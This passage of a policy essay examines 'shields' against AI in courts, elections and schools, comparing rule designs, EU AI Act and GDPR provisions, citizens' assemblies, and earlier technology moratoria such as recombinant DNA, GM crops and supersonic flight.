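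Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, he asks what they are comparing AI with. Their baseline seems to be institutions as they ought to work, with accountable courts and universities devoted to free inquiry, but real institutions often fall short of that. The choice of baseline matters to someone who cannot afford a lawyer, because the alternative to a chatbot's imperfect advice may be no advice at all. Perlman makes this point in a passage quoted by Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

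The reviewer, Paul Horwitz, thinks Perlman's question is somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about institutions as social processes and not just about what they produce. He describes the dispute as between ordinary cost-benefit analysis and a precautionary approach, which would suit a catastrophic and irreversible threat. He also doubts that AI started the institutions' decline. In 2020, reporters at the New York Times criticized the paper's opinion editor, and the publisher gave in to them and later fired him. Horwitz takes this as a sign that staff had stopped accepting the paper's division of roles well before AI could be to blame. If he is right that AI speeds up a decline with other causes, keeping AI out of institutions would slow the decline but not stop it.

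Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", but their remedies are much milder than that diagnosis. They recommend tackling inequality, reforming elections and corporate governance, and acting locally, especially in schools and municipal government. They dismiss voluntary ethics principles, individual consent and risk-management guardrails as insufficient, and call for bright-line rules instead. But the outright bans they propose cover practices such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data, and neither ban would keep chatbots out of judges' chambers or university seminars.

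In the podcast *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss this gap between diagnosis and remedy, and the case for AI tools built for a particular institution. If a tool designed for courts could avoid the damage, then the damage comes from how companies build and sell AI today, and a shield should end once better tools exist.

Hartzog and Silbey's argument also gives little help in choosing what to protect, because it excludes very little. They write that they could make similar arguments about medicine, public transportation, families, religious institutions and finance.

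Perlman's question refutes the general claim that AI destroys institutions, because a court that many people cannot afford to use is already failing them. But AI can still weaken other things institutions do, such as training successors and giving people a chance to object, and these don't show up in counts of cases closed or essays graded. Suppose a public defender's office uses AI to handle twice as many cases and stops hiring junior lawyers. Its clients may be better off this year, but in fifteen years the office may have nobody experienced enough to notice when the AI is wrong.

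### Courts, elections, schools and weather forecasts compared

The four questions give different answers for different tasks within a domain, so the answers below are rough judgments.

| Question | Courts | Elections | Schools | Weather forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the value lie partly in a human doing it? | Yes, for verdicts and sentences | Yes, for voting | Yes, for students' own work; partly for teaching | No |
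| Does it authorize or correct other domains? | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly | No |
| Does it form the people who will judge AI? | Slightly, through jury service | Partly, through public debate | Yes | No |
| Would people lose a skill that is hard to rebuild? | Probably | Possibly, among voters | Yes, if children never acquire it | Possibly |

Forecasters who only pass on a model's output may lose the ability to tell when it is wrong, and training their replacements could take years. But forecasts can be checked against the next day's weather, so a decline would show up in the records. A weather service could also preserve the skill by having some staff forecast without AI. Lost skill alone is therefore a better argument for regular practice than for a ban.

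Courts are in a worse position, because nothing happens soon afterward to show whether a sentence was just. If judges' reasoning deteriorated, other judges would be best placed to notice, but they might have come to rely on the same software. Courts could require practice too, though it would be harder to tell whether it was working.

The most important things in an election are that citizens make up their own minds and that their votes decide who governs. The case for a shield is strong for the vote itself, and fairly strong for voters' ability to find out what is true, since deceived voters cannot correct many mistakes. It is weak for most campaign office work, such as writing fundraising emails, because it matters much less whether a person or a chatbot does it.

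Schools correct other institutions only indirectly, through students who will later serve on juries and vote in the elections that decide what AI may do. Children also risk never learning a skill such as writing, whereas an adult who stops writing can take it up again. This argument applies to the work that students do themselves, and it is strongest for young children who are learning to read, write and reason. It does not justify stopping a teacher from using AI to translate a letter to parents.

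## How a shield can be built and when it ends

A school that wants children to write their own essays but lets teachers use AI to translate letters needs more than one kind of rule. Six kinds are available, and they differ in what triggers them, whom they bind and how they tend to fail.

| Rule | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What it permits | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Any use of the kind it names | Suppliers, users or both | Everything outside its definition | The definition covers too much or goes out of date |
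| Moratorium | Any such use before the end date or condition | Usually the institution | The same use afterwards, and sometimes trials in the meantime | It ends with nothing learned, or officials extend it out of habit |
| Reserved decision | A particular decision, such as a sentence or a grade | The official who decides | AI help with the work around the decision | The official approves whatever the software recommends |
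| Speed limit or compulsory delay | A change that is too fast, or the arrival of a new system | Whoever runs the system | The same change, but later or more gradually | Nobody uses the extra time, or the change is too gradual to trigger the rule |
| Right to opt out or to a human decision | An objection, or a decision about a person | The organization that decides | AI for everybody else | Few people use the right |
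| Staged adoption | The results of each trial | The institution and its suppliers | AI in a growing number of places | The trial sites are unusual, or the trial becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should |

### Bans and reserved decisions

The European Union already has some permanent bans. Since February 2025, its AI Act has outlawed a short list of practices, including using AI to infer the emotions of students or employees, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban applies however accurate the emotion detector is, so it is a shield for schools and workplaces. It is also more precise than a ban on "AI in schools", which could be read to cover word processors.

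Someone still has to keep such a list up to date. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its first review of the list in May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission thought it was too early to judge the existing bans, but noticed that they might not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. The EU adopted a ban on those systems in June, and it took effect on December 2, 2026. A ban on AI tutors would meet much more resistance, because few companies would openly defend the systems the EU banned in June.

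A rule that reserves a decision for a person doesn't need to define AI. "Only a judge may pass sentence" will mean the same thing in twenty years, whatever software judges are using. The best-known weakness of such rules is that the human sign-off can become a formality. Another is that the important choice may come before the reserved decision. If only a dean may admit students, but software picks which 50 of 500 applications she reads, the software has already rejected the other 450 applicants.

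### Speed limits

Stock exchanges have long experience of slowing down a fast, automated system. American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 percent in a day, according to Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers* gives the current thresholds, which compare the S&P 500 index with its close on the previous day:

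- A fall of 7 percent halts all trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13 percent. Neither causes a halt from 3:25 p.m. onward.
- A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

A separate rule for single stocks sets a band around the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes, often 5, 10 or 20 percent in either direction. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Some exchanges also hold every incoming order for a fraction of a second, which reduces the advantage of being fastest.

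On March 9, 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent less than five minutes after trading opened (Morris, *Wall Street circuit breakers*, 2020). The fall triggered the first market-wide trading halt since 1997. Three days later, another fall of more than 7 percent stopped trading again. The halts gave traders time to think but did not remove the reasons for selling.

To copy this, an institution would need a number to watch. Suppose higher courts normally overturn 8 percent of a court's appealed rulings, and the court agrees to suspend its AI drafting software for three months if that reaches 12 percent. With 200 appeals a year, a suspension would take 24 reversals instead of the usual 16, which would happen by chance about one year in thirty. With only 50 appeals, it would take 6 reversals instead of 4, which would happen by chance about one year in five. The court would also have only a few dozen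 appeal results to go on, arriving many months after its rulings, while an exchange gets new prices continuously.

The court would also need a fallback. Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell their shares, but a court cannot stop hearing cases for three months. It would have to go back to human drafting, which works only if it still employs enough people who can draft.

Circuit breakers also miss slow declines. Because the exchanges reset the thresholds every day, an index that lost 6 percent on each of five days would be down 27 percent without triggering a halt. Institutions are more likely to change gradually like this, with AI taking over a few more tasks each term. The rule for single stocks suggests a better model, because it limits movement relative to the recent past. A school district could let the share of lessons that use AI rise by no more than five percentage points a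 year. AI could still reach half of all lessons, but that would take at least ten years, and by then the district would know how the first classes had turned out.

A compulsory delay is simpler because nobody has to measure anything. A district could require every new AI feature to stay switched off until the following school year. That would stop features from entering classrooms unnoticed through a software update, though it would also delay improvements. The delay achieves little unless the district assigns somebody to test the feature in the meantime.

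Some researchers want to build a similar delay into the software. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that people accept AI answers too easily because the answers are fluent and look finished. They propose having several AI programs disagree in front of users, with one playing devil's advocate, and asking users to justify their own conclusions. Most recent research aims instead to make AI effortless to use. When Xu and colleagues used software to classify 1,223 papers on how people use AI, they found that 67 percent of those from early 2026 had this aim, while 13 percent defended human judgment.

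Their remedy is still a theory, and they concede it will be hard to test. Eye movements that jump between conflicting arguments may mean a user is thinking hard, or that she is confused. A judge who has to read two opposing AI drafts might reason more carefully, or she might get into the habit of skipping one.

### The right to a human decision

The best-known individual right against automation is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. People have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated ..." if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A typical case is a bank's software refusing a loan with no human involved. According to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, an organization may automate such a decision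 only if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorizes it. Even then, the organization must provide safeguards, which may include access to a human.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, although the article's phrase "right not to be subject" sounds like a right that people have to claim. The difference matters because most people never complain. If Article 22 is a ban, a company can break it even if nobody objects.

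The word "solely" limits the right. Article 22 normally does not apply if software makes a recommendation and an employee makes the decision, so an organization can avoid it by adding a person at the end. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

Governments have started to loosen the right. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 with new provisions on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The British ban had no set end date, but it lasted less than eight years.

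The European Commission also wants to make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa. The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, seem less keen. By March 2026 a draft Council text appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states settled their position on the wider package in October. Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. For now, Article 22 still applies in the EU.

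### How the EU AI Act treats courts, elections and schools

Article 22 gives rights to individuals, while the AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers. The Act bans some uses outright and places duties on suppliers and users for high-risk uses, including many in justice, elections and education. Most other uses face light duties or none.

A system in one of these areas can avoid the high-risk tier if it does not materially influence a decision. According to CCBE (2025), which represents Europe's bars and law societies, a system can qualify by performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a human has already finished, or detecting patterns in past decisions. Preparing material for a human assessment also qualifies. A system that profiles individuals can never use these exceptions.

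Examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and its matching guidance on education show where the boundary is.

| Domain | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Drafting rulings; choosing precedents to fit the facts of a case | Transcribing hearings; searching case law by keyword; assigning cases by workload |
| Elections | Chatbots that persuade voters; apps that match voters with parties; targeting political ads | Drafting slogans for a party to review; scanning and counting ballots; neutral information about voting |
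| Education | Deciding admissions; grading; placing students by level; monitoring exams for cheating | Language apps that students choose to use; plagiarism checks on homework; pronunciation feedback that does not affect grades |

This approach suits courts fairly well, because they mainly make decisions about people. The Commission also makes it hard for a system to avoid the high-risk tier by being split into parts. Software that only extracts facts from claims could be exempt, but if it also finds similar cases and suggests text for the ruling, the Commission assesses the functions together. It is less clear what would happen if a court bought the same functions from three suppliers.

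The scheme suits schools poorly. Study software that a child uses for every assignment can stay outside the high-risk tier as long as it does not affect her grades, level or admission. Yet it could influence her writing far more than a program that monitors her during an exam. Shielding schools because children may never learn to write would require a different rule.

The Act does not fully reserve judicial decisions for humans either. The passage reserving them is in the preamble, which only guides how the law is interpreted. Under the binding articles, a court may use software that drafts entire rulings if the supplier and the court fulfill their duties, including human oversight.

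Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, published on July 24, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), postponed them. The main dates are now:

- February 2, 2025: the original bans took effect.
- December 2, 2026: the ban on AI that generates abusive sexual images took effect.
- December 2, 2027: the duties start for high-risk uses in areas such as justice, elections, education and employment.
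- August 2, 2028: the duties start for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

According to the text of the amending law (Council of the EU, 2026), the postponement was due to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The EU has delayed the rules but not the technology, which is the opposite of what a shield is for. Suppliers can keep selling in the meantime, and if they have lawfully sold a type of system before the duties start, they can go on selling it without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Under the original Act, however, systems intended for public authorities had only until August 2030 to comply. A company that makes grading software for private schools therefore has a good reason to launch it before December 2027.

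### Adopting AI in stages

Staged adoption follows van de Poel's advice to introduce a technology gradually and be ready to stop. A school district could try an AI tutor in 10 schools, then in 50, and finally in all of them, expanding only if the previous stage met a target set beforehand.

Trials often mislead, though. If schools volunteer, the first ten will probably have the most enthusiastic teachers, and the supplier will probably give them extra help. Choosing the schools by lottery solves the first problem but not the second. The trial also has to be able to fail. Once ten schools have trained their staff and rewritten their lessons, the district may find it easier to call the results promising than to return to the old lessons.

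The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one "regulatory sandbox" running by August 2, 2027. In a sandbox, companies can develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision before they sell it. These tests can help show whether a product works and complies with the law, but they are unlikely to last long enough to show how five years of use would change a school.

### When a shield ends

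A shield can end on a fixed date, when evidence reaches a set threshold, by a vote, or automatically unless somebody renews it. A fixed date is the easiest to understand and plan for, but it can arrive before anyone has learned anything.

A shield can be set to end once evidence meets a threshold. For example, a school district could allow AI tutors once a trial shows that children who used them for two years write as well without help as children who did not. The model in the trial will be outdated by then, so the threshold should be based on the children's skills or on a test that newer models can also take. The district would also have to exempt the trial from its ban, since otherwise nobody could produce the evidence.

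Somebody must decide when the threshold has been met, and that decision may never come. The European Commission faced this problem when it proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties for areas such as justice and education would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidelines were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. Lawmakers kept only the date. The Commission's condition would have started rules rather than ended them, but a shield could combine a threshold with a final date in the same way. The district could admit AI tutors as soon as they passed the test, or hold a vote after four years if they had not passed by then.

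A vote can reflect things that no trial measures, such as whether parents want an AI tutor even if it works. Much then depends on whether the shield has an expiry date. If a city council splits evenly, a permanent ban stays in force, but a shield with an expiry date lapses because there is no majority to renew it. An expiry date therefore shifts the burden of persuasion from the shield's opponents to its supporters, who have to keep winning votes to renew it.

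Limits on facial recognition in American cities show how a shield can end without anyone having learned much. As Pele recounts in The Conversation, about a dozen cities restricted or banned police use of the technology between 2019 and 2021. From 2022 many of them began to back away from these limits because people thought that crime was rising. A rise in crime is a reason to want better policing, but it doesn't show how often the software picks out the wrong person or how many cases it solves. A city needed a research plan to have better evidence on those questions in 2022 than in 2019. It could have tested the software on old footage, or compared its own record of solving crimes with that of similar cities that had kept the software.

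New York could repeat this mistake even though its pause comes with a study. If the coalition only holds meetings, the city will have no new facts about third graders next September. Testing how well they write this school year would let the coalition later compare them with children in schools that use AI. The city's high school pilots can't provide this evidence, because a sixteen-year-old who uses a chatbot has already learned to write.

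### Who can agree on everyone's behalf

Legislatures have the clearest authority to impose or lift a shield, and they can pay for the research too. Professional bodies such as bar associations and medical boards know the work better, and many can discipline members who break their rules. But they also want to protect their members' incomes. Clients have no vote in a bar association, and its ban on AI legal advice may be protecting them from bad advice or protecting lawyers from cheap competition.

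A referendum gives everybody a vote, but usually only on a yes-or-no question, so voters who want AI to translate in court but not to decide cases can't say so on the ballot. Citizens' assemblies handle such details better. Their members, chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population, hear experts, deliberate for several days and make recommendations. In Denmark's consensus conferences, which began in the 1980s, a smaller panel of citizens questions experts in public and then writes a report to inform parliament and the public.

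In November 2025 a research center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held a citizens' assembly on AI (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It sent letters to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered its questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend, and a weighted lottery chose 40 of them. They met for four days over two weekends and questioned experts and two members of the national parliament. They reduced eight groups of issues to five and approved 20 proposals.

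The participants asked that AI not be used systematically in every area of life and that everyone be free to choose whether to use it. This comes close to endorsing shields, but none of their 20 proposals would keep AI out of a particular domain. Their proposals included a federal AI office, a label for human-made work and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. On average, they also viewed AI more favorably at the end than at the start. An informed public may therefore not support shields.

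Critics object that such bodies are unrepresentative, slow and easy to ignore. The Swiss assembly partly supports the first complaint. Only 2.5 percent of the people invited were willing to attend, and 49 percent of those had a university-level education, compared with 44 percent of everyone who answered the questionnaire. The lottery overcorrected, lowering the share to 38 percent, but no lottery can correct for the missing opinions of the 90 percent who didn't answer. The organizer also had an interest in the outcome. A professor from the AI center gave the introductory talk, and the participants went on to propose lasting funding for AI research, naming EPFL as one possible recipient. They did, however, rate the center's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

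Citizens can deliberate quickly once somebody convenes them. The Swiss participants needed four days, and the center published their proposals three months later. Getting a government to convene an assembly can take much longer. An Irish parliamentary committee called for one on AI in its first report, in December 2025, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and its vice chair was still urging the government to act, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A permanent assembly would avoid that wait, and a report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends one for Britain.

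The hardest objection to answer is that politicians can ignore an assembly's recommendations. The Swiss proposals are not binding. The EPFL AI Center called them a "working basis" for political reflection and recorded no effect on policy when it published them. An assembly would have more influence if officials had to make a decision soon afterward. A city whose shield expires in September could hold one in the spring, so that council members would have its recommendations when they voted on renewal.

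## What earlier moratoria on technologies achieved

Scientists and governments have held back technologies before, for periods ranging from a few months to half a century. The five cases below also differ in who imposed the restraint and how well it worked. Only one, police use of facial recognition, involves AI. Some of the restraints were not strictly moratoria, because nobody set a date or condition for reviewing them.

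### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the instructor contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop, because bacteria carrying a cancer gene might spread among people. Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later, other scientists copied foreign genes inside *E. coli*, and the worry became widespread.

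In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, these were making self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to self-copying DNA. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

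The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California, and most agreed that the research should continue under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the guidelines in July 1976. They required stricter containment for riskier experiments, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and showers. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold funding.

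The pause briefly delayed research and gave scientists time to agree on rules for finding out how dangerous the experiments were. The pause produced no data on the dangers, but within a few years scientists' experience working under the rules showed that they were minimal. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the NIH revised the guidelines in December 1978, and that the new version suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

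Commercial interest was already growing during the moratorium. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco later broke the rules that came out of Asilomar while racing to clone the insulin gene.

The scientists at Asilomar mostly discussed safety and said little about whether the public wanted genetic engineering or who should decide. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a new genetic engineering laboratory, imposed its own three-month moratorium. It appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighborhood leaders, and the board recommended going beyond the NIH guidelines. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, counts 90 communities in Greater Boston that had passed their own rules by 2024. The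 area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of them anyway, but Scheffler finds that companies came to value local rules, which made a public outcry less likely to disrupt their investments.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops and foods without announcing a moratorium. In 1999, several governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that any moratorium existed, but the WTO's panel found that one had run from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). The complaining countries said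 it began in October 1998.

The halt was easy to enforce because companies could not sell a new GM product without approval. More than 25 products were waiting, according to the US Trade Representative (USTR), and six member states had also imposed their own bans. The EU adopted its labeling rules in 2003 and approved a GM maize the next year. The condition for ending the halt therefore concerned consent more than safety, since a label lets shoppers refuse a product that scientists consider harmless.

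When the WTO panel ruled in 2006, it objected to "undue delay" but did not examine whether GM products were safe, and it imposed no sanctions. Lieberman and Zito report in *Contested frames* that GM foods were still hard to find in European shops four years later, so the moratorium had not been the only obstacle. American industry groups put the cost to US exporters at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. The groups had an interest in a high figure, but it also leaves out any losses to farmers and consumers elsewhere because crops came late.

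### Editing the genes of future children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so that the resulting children can pass the changes on. Many countries prohibit it, including 29 that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty, according to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Scientists had also called for restraint, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and China sent him to prison.

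In March 2019, 18 scientists proposed that governments publicly pledge not to allow births from heritable genome editing for about five years (Reints, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, 2019). The five years passed without a worldwide agreement. In May 2025, three organizations of gene and cell therapy specialists called for a ten-year global moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November because companies were trying to make the practice seem normal.

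The proposed moratorium covers births but allows laboratory research on embryos. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) describes recent work at Columbia University on base editing, a more precise way to alter DNA, and still wants a temporary moratorium on heritable use. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) oppose any use for at least ten years because safety is unproven, ethical questions remain open and there is little medical need. If they are right about the lack of need, waiting would do patients little harm. But laboratory research cannot show how edited children fare as adults, so part of the safety question would remain unanswered after another ten years.

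### Supersonic flight over the United States

In the 1960s and 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how the public reacted to sonic booms, the thunderlike cracks that aircraft cause when they fly faster than sound. The backlash was so strong that in 1973 the agency banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, except for authorized research and tests. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to stop booms but banned supersonic speed itself because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and nobody could monitor booms well enough to enforce a limit.

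Compliance was almost automatic, since few companies could build a supersonic aircraft and anyone on the ground could hear a violation. In 1973 the FAA had already suggested that supersonic flight without an audible boom might become possible. Tests by NASA, and by the company Boom Supersonic in February 2025, showed that at the right speed and altitude, and in the right weather, the atmosphere bends the shock waves away before they reach the ground. People below hear only a low rumble, which NASA compared to background street noise.

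President Trump ordered the repeal of the ban on supersonic flight over land in June 2025. A year later, the FAA proposed replacing the speed limit with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the sonic boom's pressure at ground level. The public could comment until August 17, 2026, and the ban was still in force later that month, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Final noise standards are due by June 2027.

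The exemption for tests allowed research into flying without a boom, but the FAA had no deadline for reconsidering the ban. The ban also removed much of the reason to build a quiet aircraft, because even a silent one would have been illegal. The FAA expects its proposal to save about $2.4 million in paperwork, but it has no figure for the aircraft companies might have built.

### Police facial recognition

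In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using facial recognition, because of concern about intrusive surveillance (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). The ban covered all 53 city departments but exempted the airport and the port. Businesses could still use the technology, and police could still use footage from private cameras (Biometric Update, *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*).

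The New Orleans city council banned facial recognition in 2020, after the police admitted to hiding their use of it for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022). The ban also covered results that someone else had obtained with the technology. In July 2022, when New Orleans had the highest murder rate in the country, the council allowed facial recognition in criminal investigations again, but still not as a "surveillance tool".

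A private network got around the new limits as well. Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, has about 5,000 cameras, and the newer ones can recognize faces. For two years it sent live alerts to officers when its software spotted someone on a watch list. Stanley (2026) writes in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the system played a role in dozens of arrests and that nobody told the people arrested. According to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), the police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025 after questions about their legality, then asked the council to loosen the rules. The council ultimately refused.

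Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the program, but his account rests on the police department's own emails, which show officers still sending photos to Project NOLA in November 2025. When a researcher complained, the department replied that these requests did not count as "use" of facial recognition. The law professor Ryan Calo called the arrangement a "shell game" in an interview with Michigan Public (2025), because surveillance by private citizens can escape the legal limits on the police.

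An unwritten norm against live facial recognition lasted longer elsewhere. Police in Tampa tried it on the streets in 2001, and their logs showed many errors and no successful matches with the police database. Chicago and Detroit later invested in similar systems but never turned them on because they expected public opposition. Stanley knows of no other American city that introduced live facial recognition before New Orleans, apart from a few small jurisdictions.

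### When a moratorium holds

Five conditions seem to help a moratorium work: few people able to break it, activity that outsiders can see, a shared professional norm, weak demand, and a defined research task. The ratings below are rough, and five cases are too few to prove a pattern.

| Case | Few actors | Visible activity | Shared norm | Weak demand | Research task | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
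| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for seven months |
| GM crops in the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, among shoppers | No | Yes, for about five years |
| Heritable genome editing | No | No | Yes | Yes, so far | Partly | Mostly, but He broke it |
| Supersonic flight | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, since 1973 |
| Police facial recognition | No | No | Only against live use | No | No | Not in New Orleans |

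New Orleans has only one police department to supervise, but any officer with a phone could send Project NOLA a photo, so counting departments understates how many actors the city had to control. The EU's task was much easier because it had to control only a single approval process.

Activity that outsiders can see is easier to control, but the pause on recombinant DNA research held even though nobody could see what scientists were doing in their laboratories. The scientists belonged to a small community, most of them depended on the same funder, and they would have struggled to publish the results of a forbidden experiment. He Jiankui broke an equally clear professional norm. The GM and supersonic cases had no such norm, and many companies disliked the rules, but officials could enforce them without the industry's agreement.

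Norms in small communities can also collapse quickly. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* includes a case study of geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet. Research on it was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than 20-fold. The taboo had also been circular, since opponents objected to experiments partly because nobody had shown that the technology was safe.

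The recombinant DNA moratorium held despite strong demand, probably because it ended so soon. Scientists who expect to resume work within a year have less reason to cheat than a company that faces an indefinite ban. The breach in the insulin race came later, when researchers were close to a valuable product.

Attaching a research task to a moratorium helps it end sensibly more than it helps it last. The supersonic ban held for decades without a deadline. AI Impacts suggests that such rules persist because people blame regulators who approve something harmful but rarely blame those who reject something useful. New Orleans council members faced a different incentive, because voters could blame them for the murder rate, and they reversed the city's ban within two years.

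### Whether these conditions hold for AI in schools and courts

A school district can fairly easily enforce a ban on buying AI tutors, because a supplier cannot get in until a few officials sign the contract, and everyone in the classroom can see the result. The EU was in a similar position when it approved GM crops. A ban on students using chatbots at home would be harder to enforce. As with the officer with a phone, thousands of people can do the same thing, and the teacher sees only the finished essay.

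Courts have fewer people to supervise, and judges have a strong professional norm of deciding cases themselves. A ban on software issuing verdicts is therefore realistic, and violations would be hard to hide. It is much harder to tell whether a judge asked a chatbot to draft her reasons. A court that forbids its own staff to use AI but accepts research from an outside firm that uses it would also repeat New Orleans's problem with Project NOLA. The rule would need to cover results that others obtain with AI, and somebody would need to check that it was followed.

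Demand is strong in both places, because AI can save teachers, students and clerks hours of work and is often free or already on their computers. Drawing the boundary is also hard. AI Impacts points out that a nuclear power plant is recognizable early in its construction, while a data center training an AI may look like one updating a search engine. Schools face the same problem with word processors that have AI features.

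Research questions are easier to define for schools than for courts. Schools can test how well children write without help. Courts can measure how often judges accept a program's errors, but not whether a sentence was just. A moratorium in schools could therefore end once researchers find an answer, but ending one in courts would probably require a vote.

### How common restraint is

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that restraint in developing technology is much more common than people assume. She lists technologies that seem valuable but people have pursued slowly or hardly at all because of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and genetically modified food. American regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing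 500,000 people a year worldwide. Without explicitly coordinating, countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, even though it might make them more competitive. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are weaker than commonly thought.

Grace was writing about the development of AI, but her argument also applies to limits on its use. It counts against the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever choices people make. The Cosmos Institute quotes and rejects a version of this claim from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs. Human cloning is a difficult case for the claim. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls that *Wired* magazine presented cloning humans as the future in the late 1990s, and that one contributor compared the fear of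 clones to racism.

The same list also supports a less encouraging reading, that people mostly give up technologies they never wanted to use every day. Hardly anyone wanted to clone a child or spray particles into the upper atmosphere. Everyone uses electricity, but a lamp works just as well on power from gas as on nuclear power. Grace also lists the development of recreational drugs, which are closer to AI because many people want to use them regularly, and bans on drugs are widely evaded.

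AI Impacts shares part of this doubt. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It is often unclear who could have captured the gains. Earlier COVID vaccines, for example, would have saved many lives but might not have earned their makers much more. AI Impacts expects the gains from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering. For example, a teacher who uses AI to grade essays has a free evening the same day.

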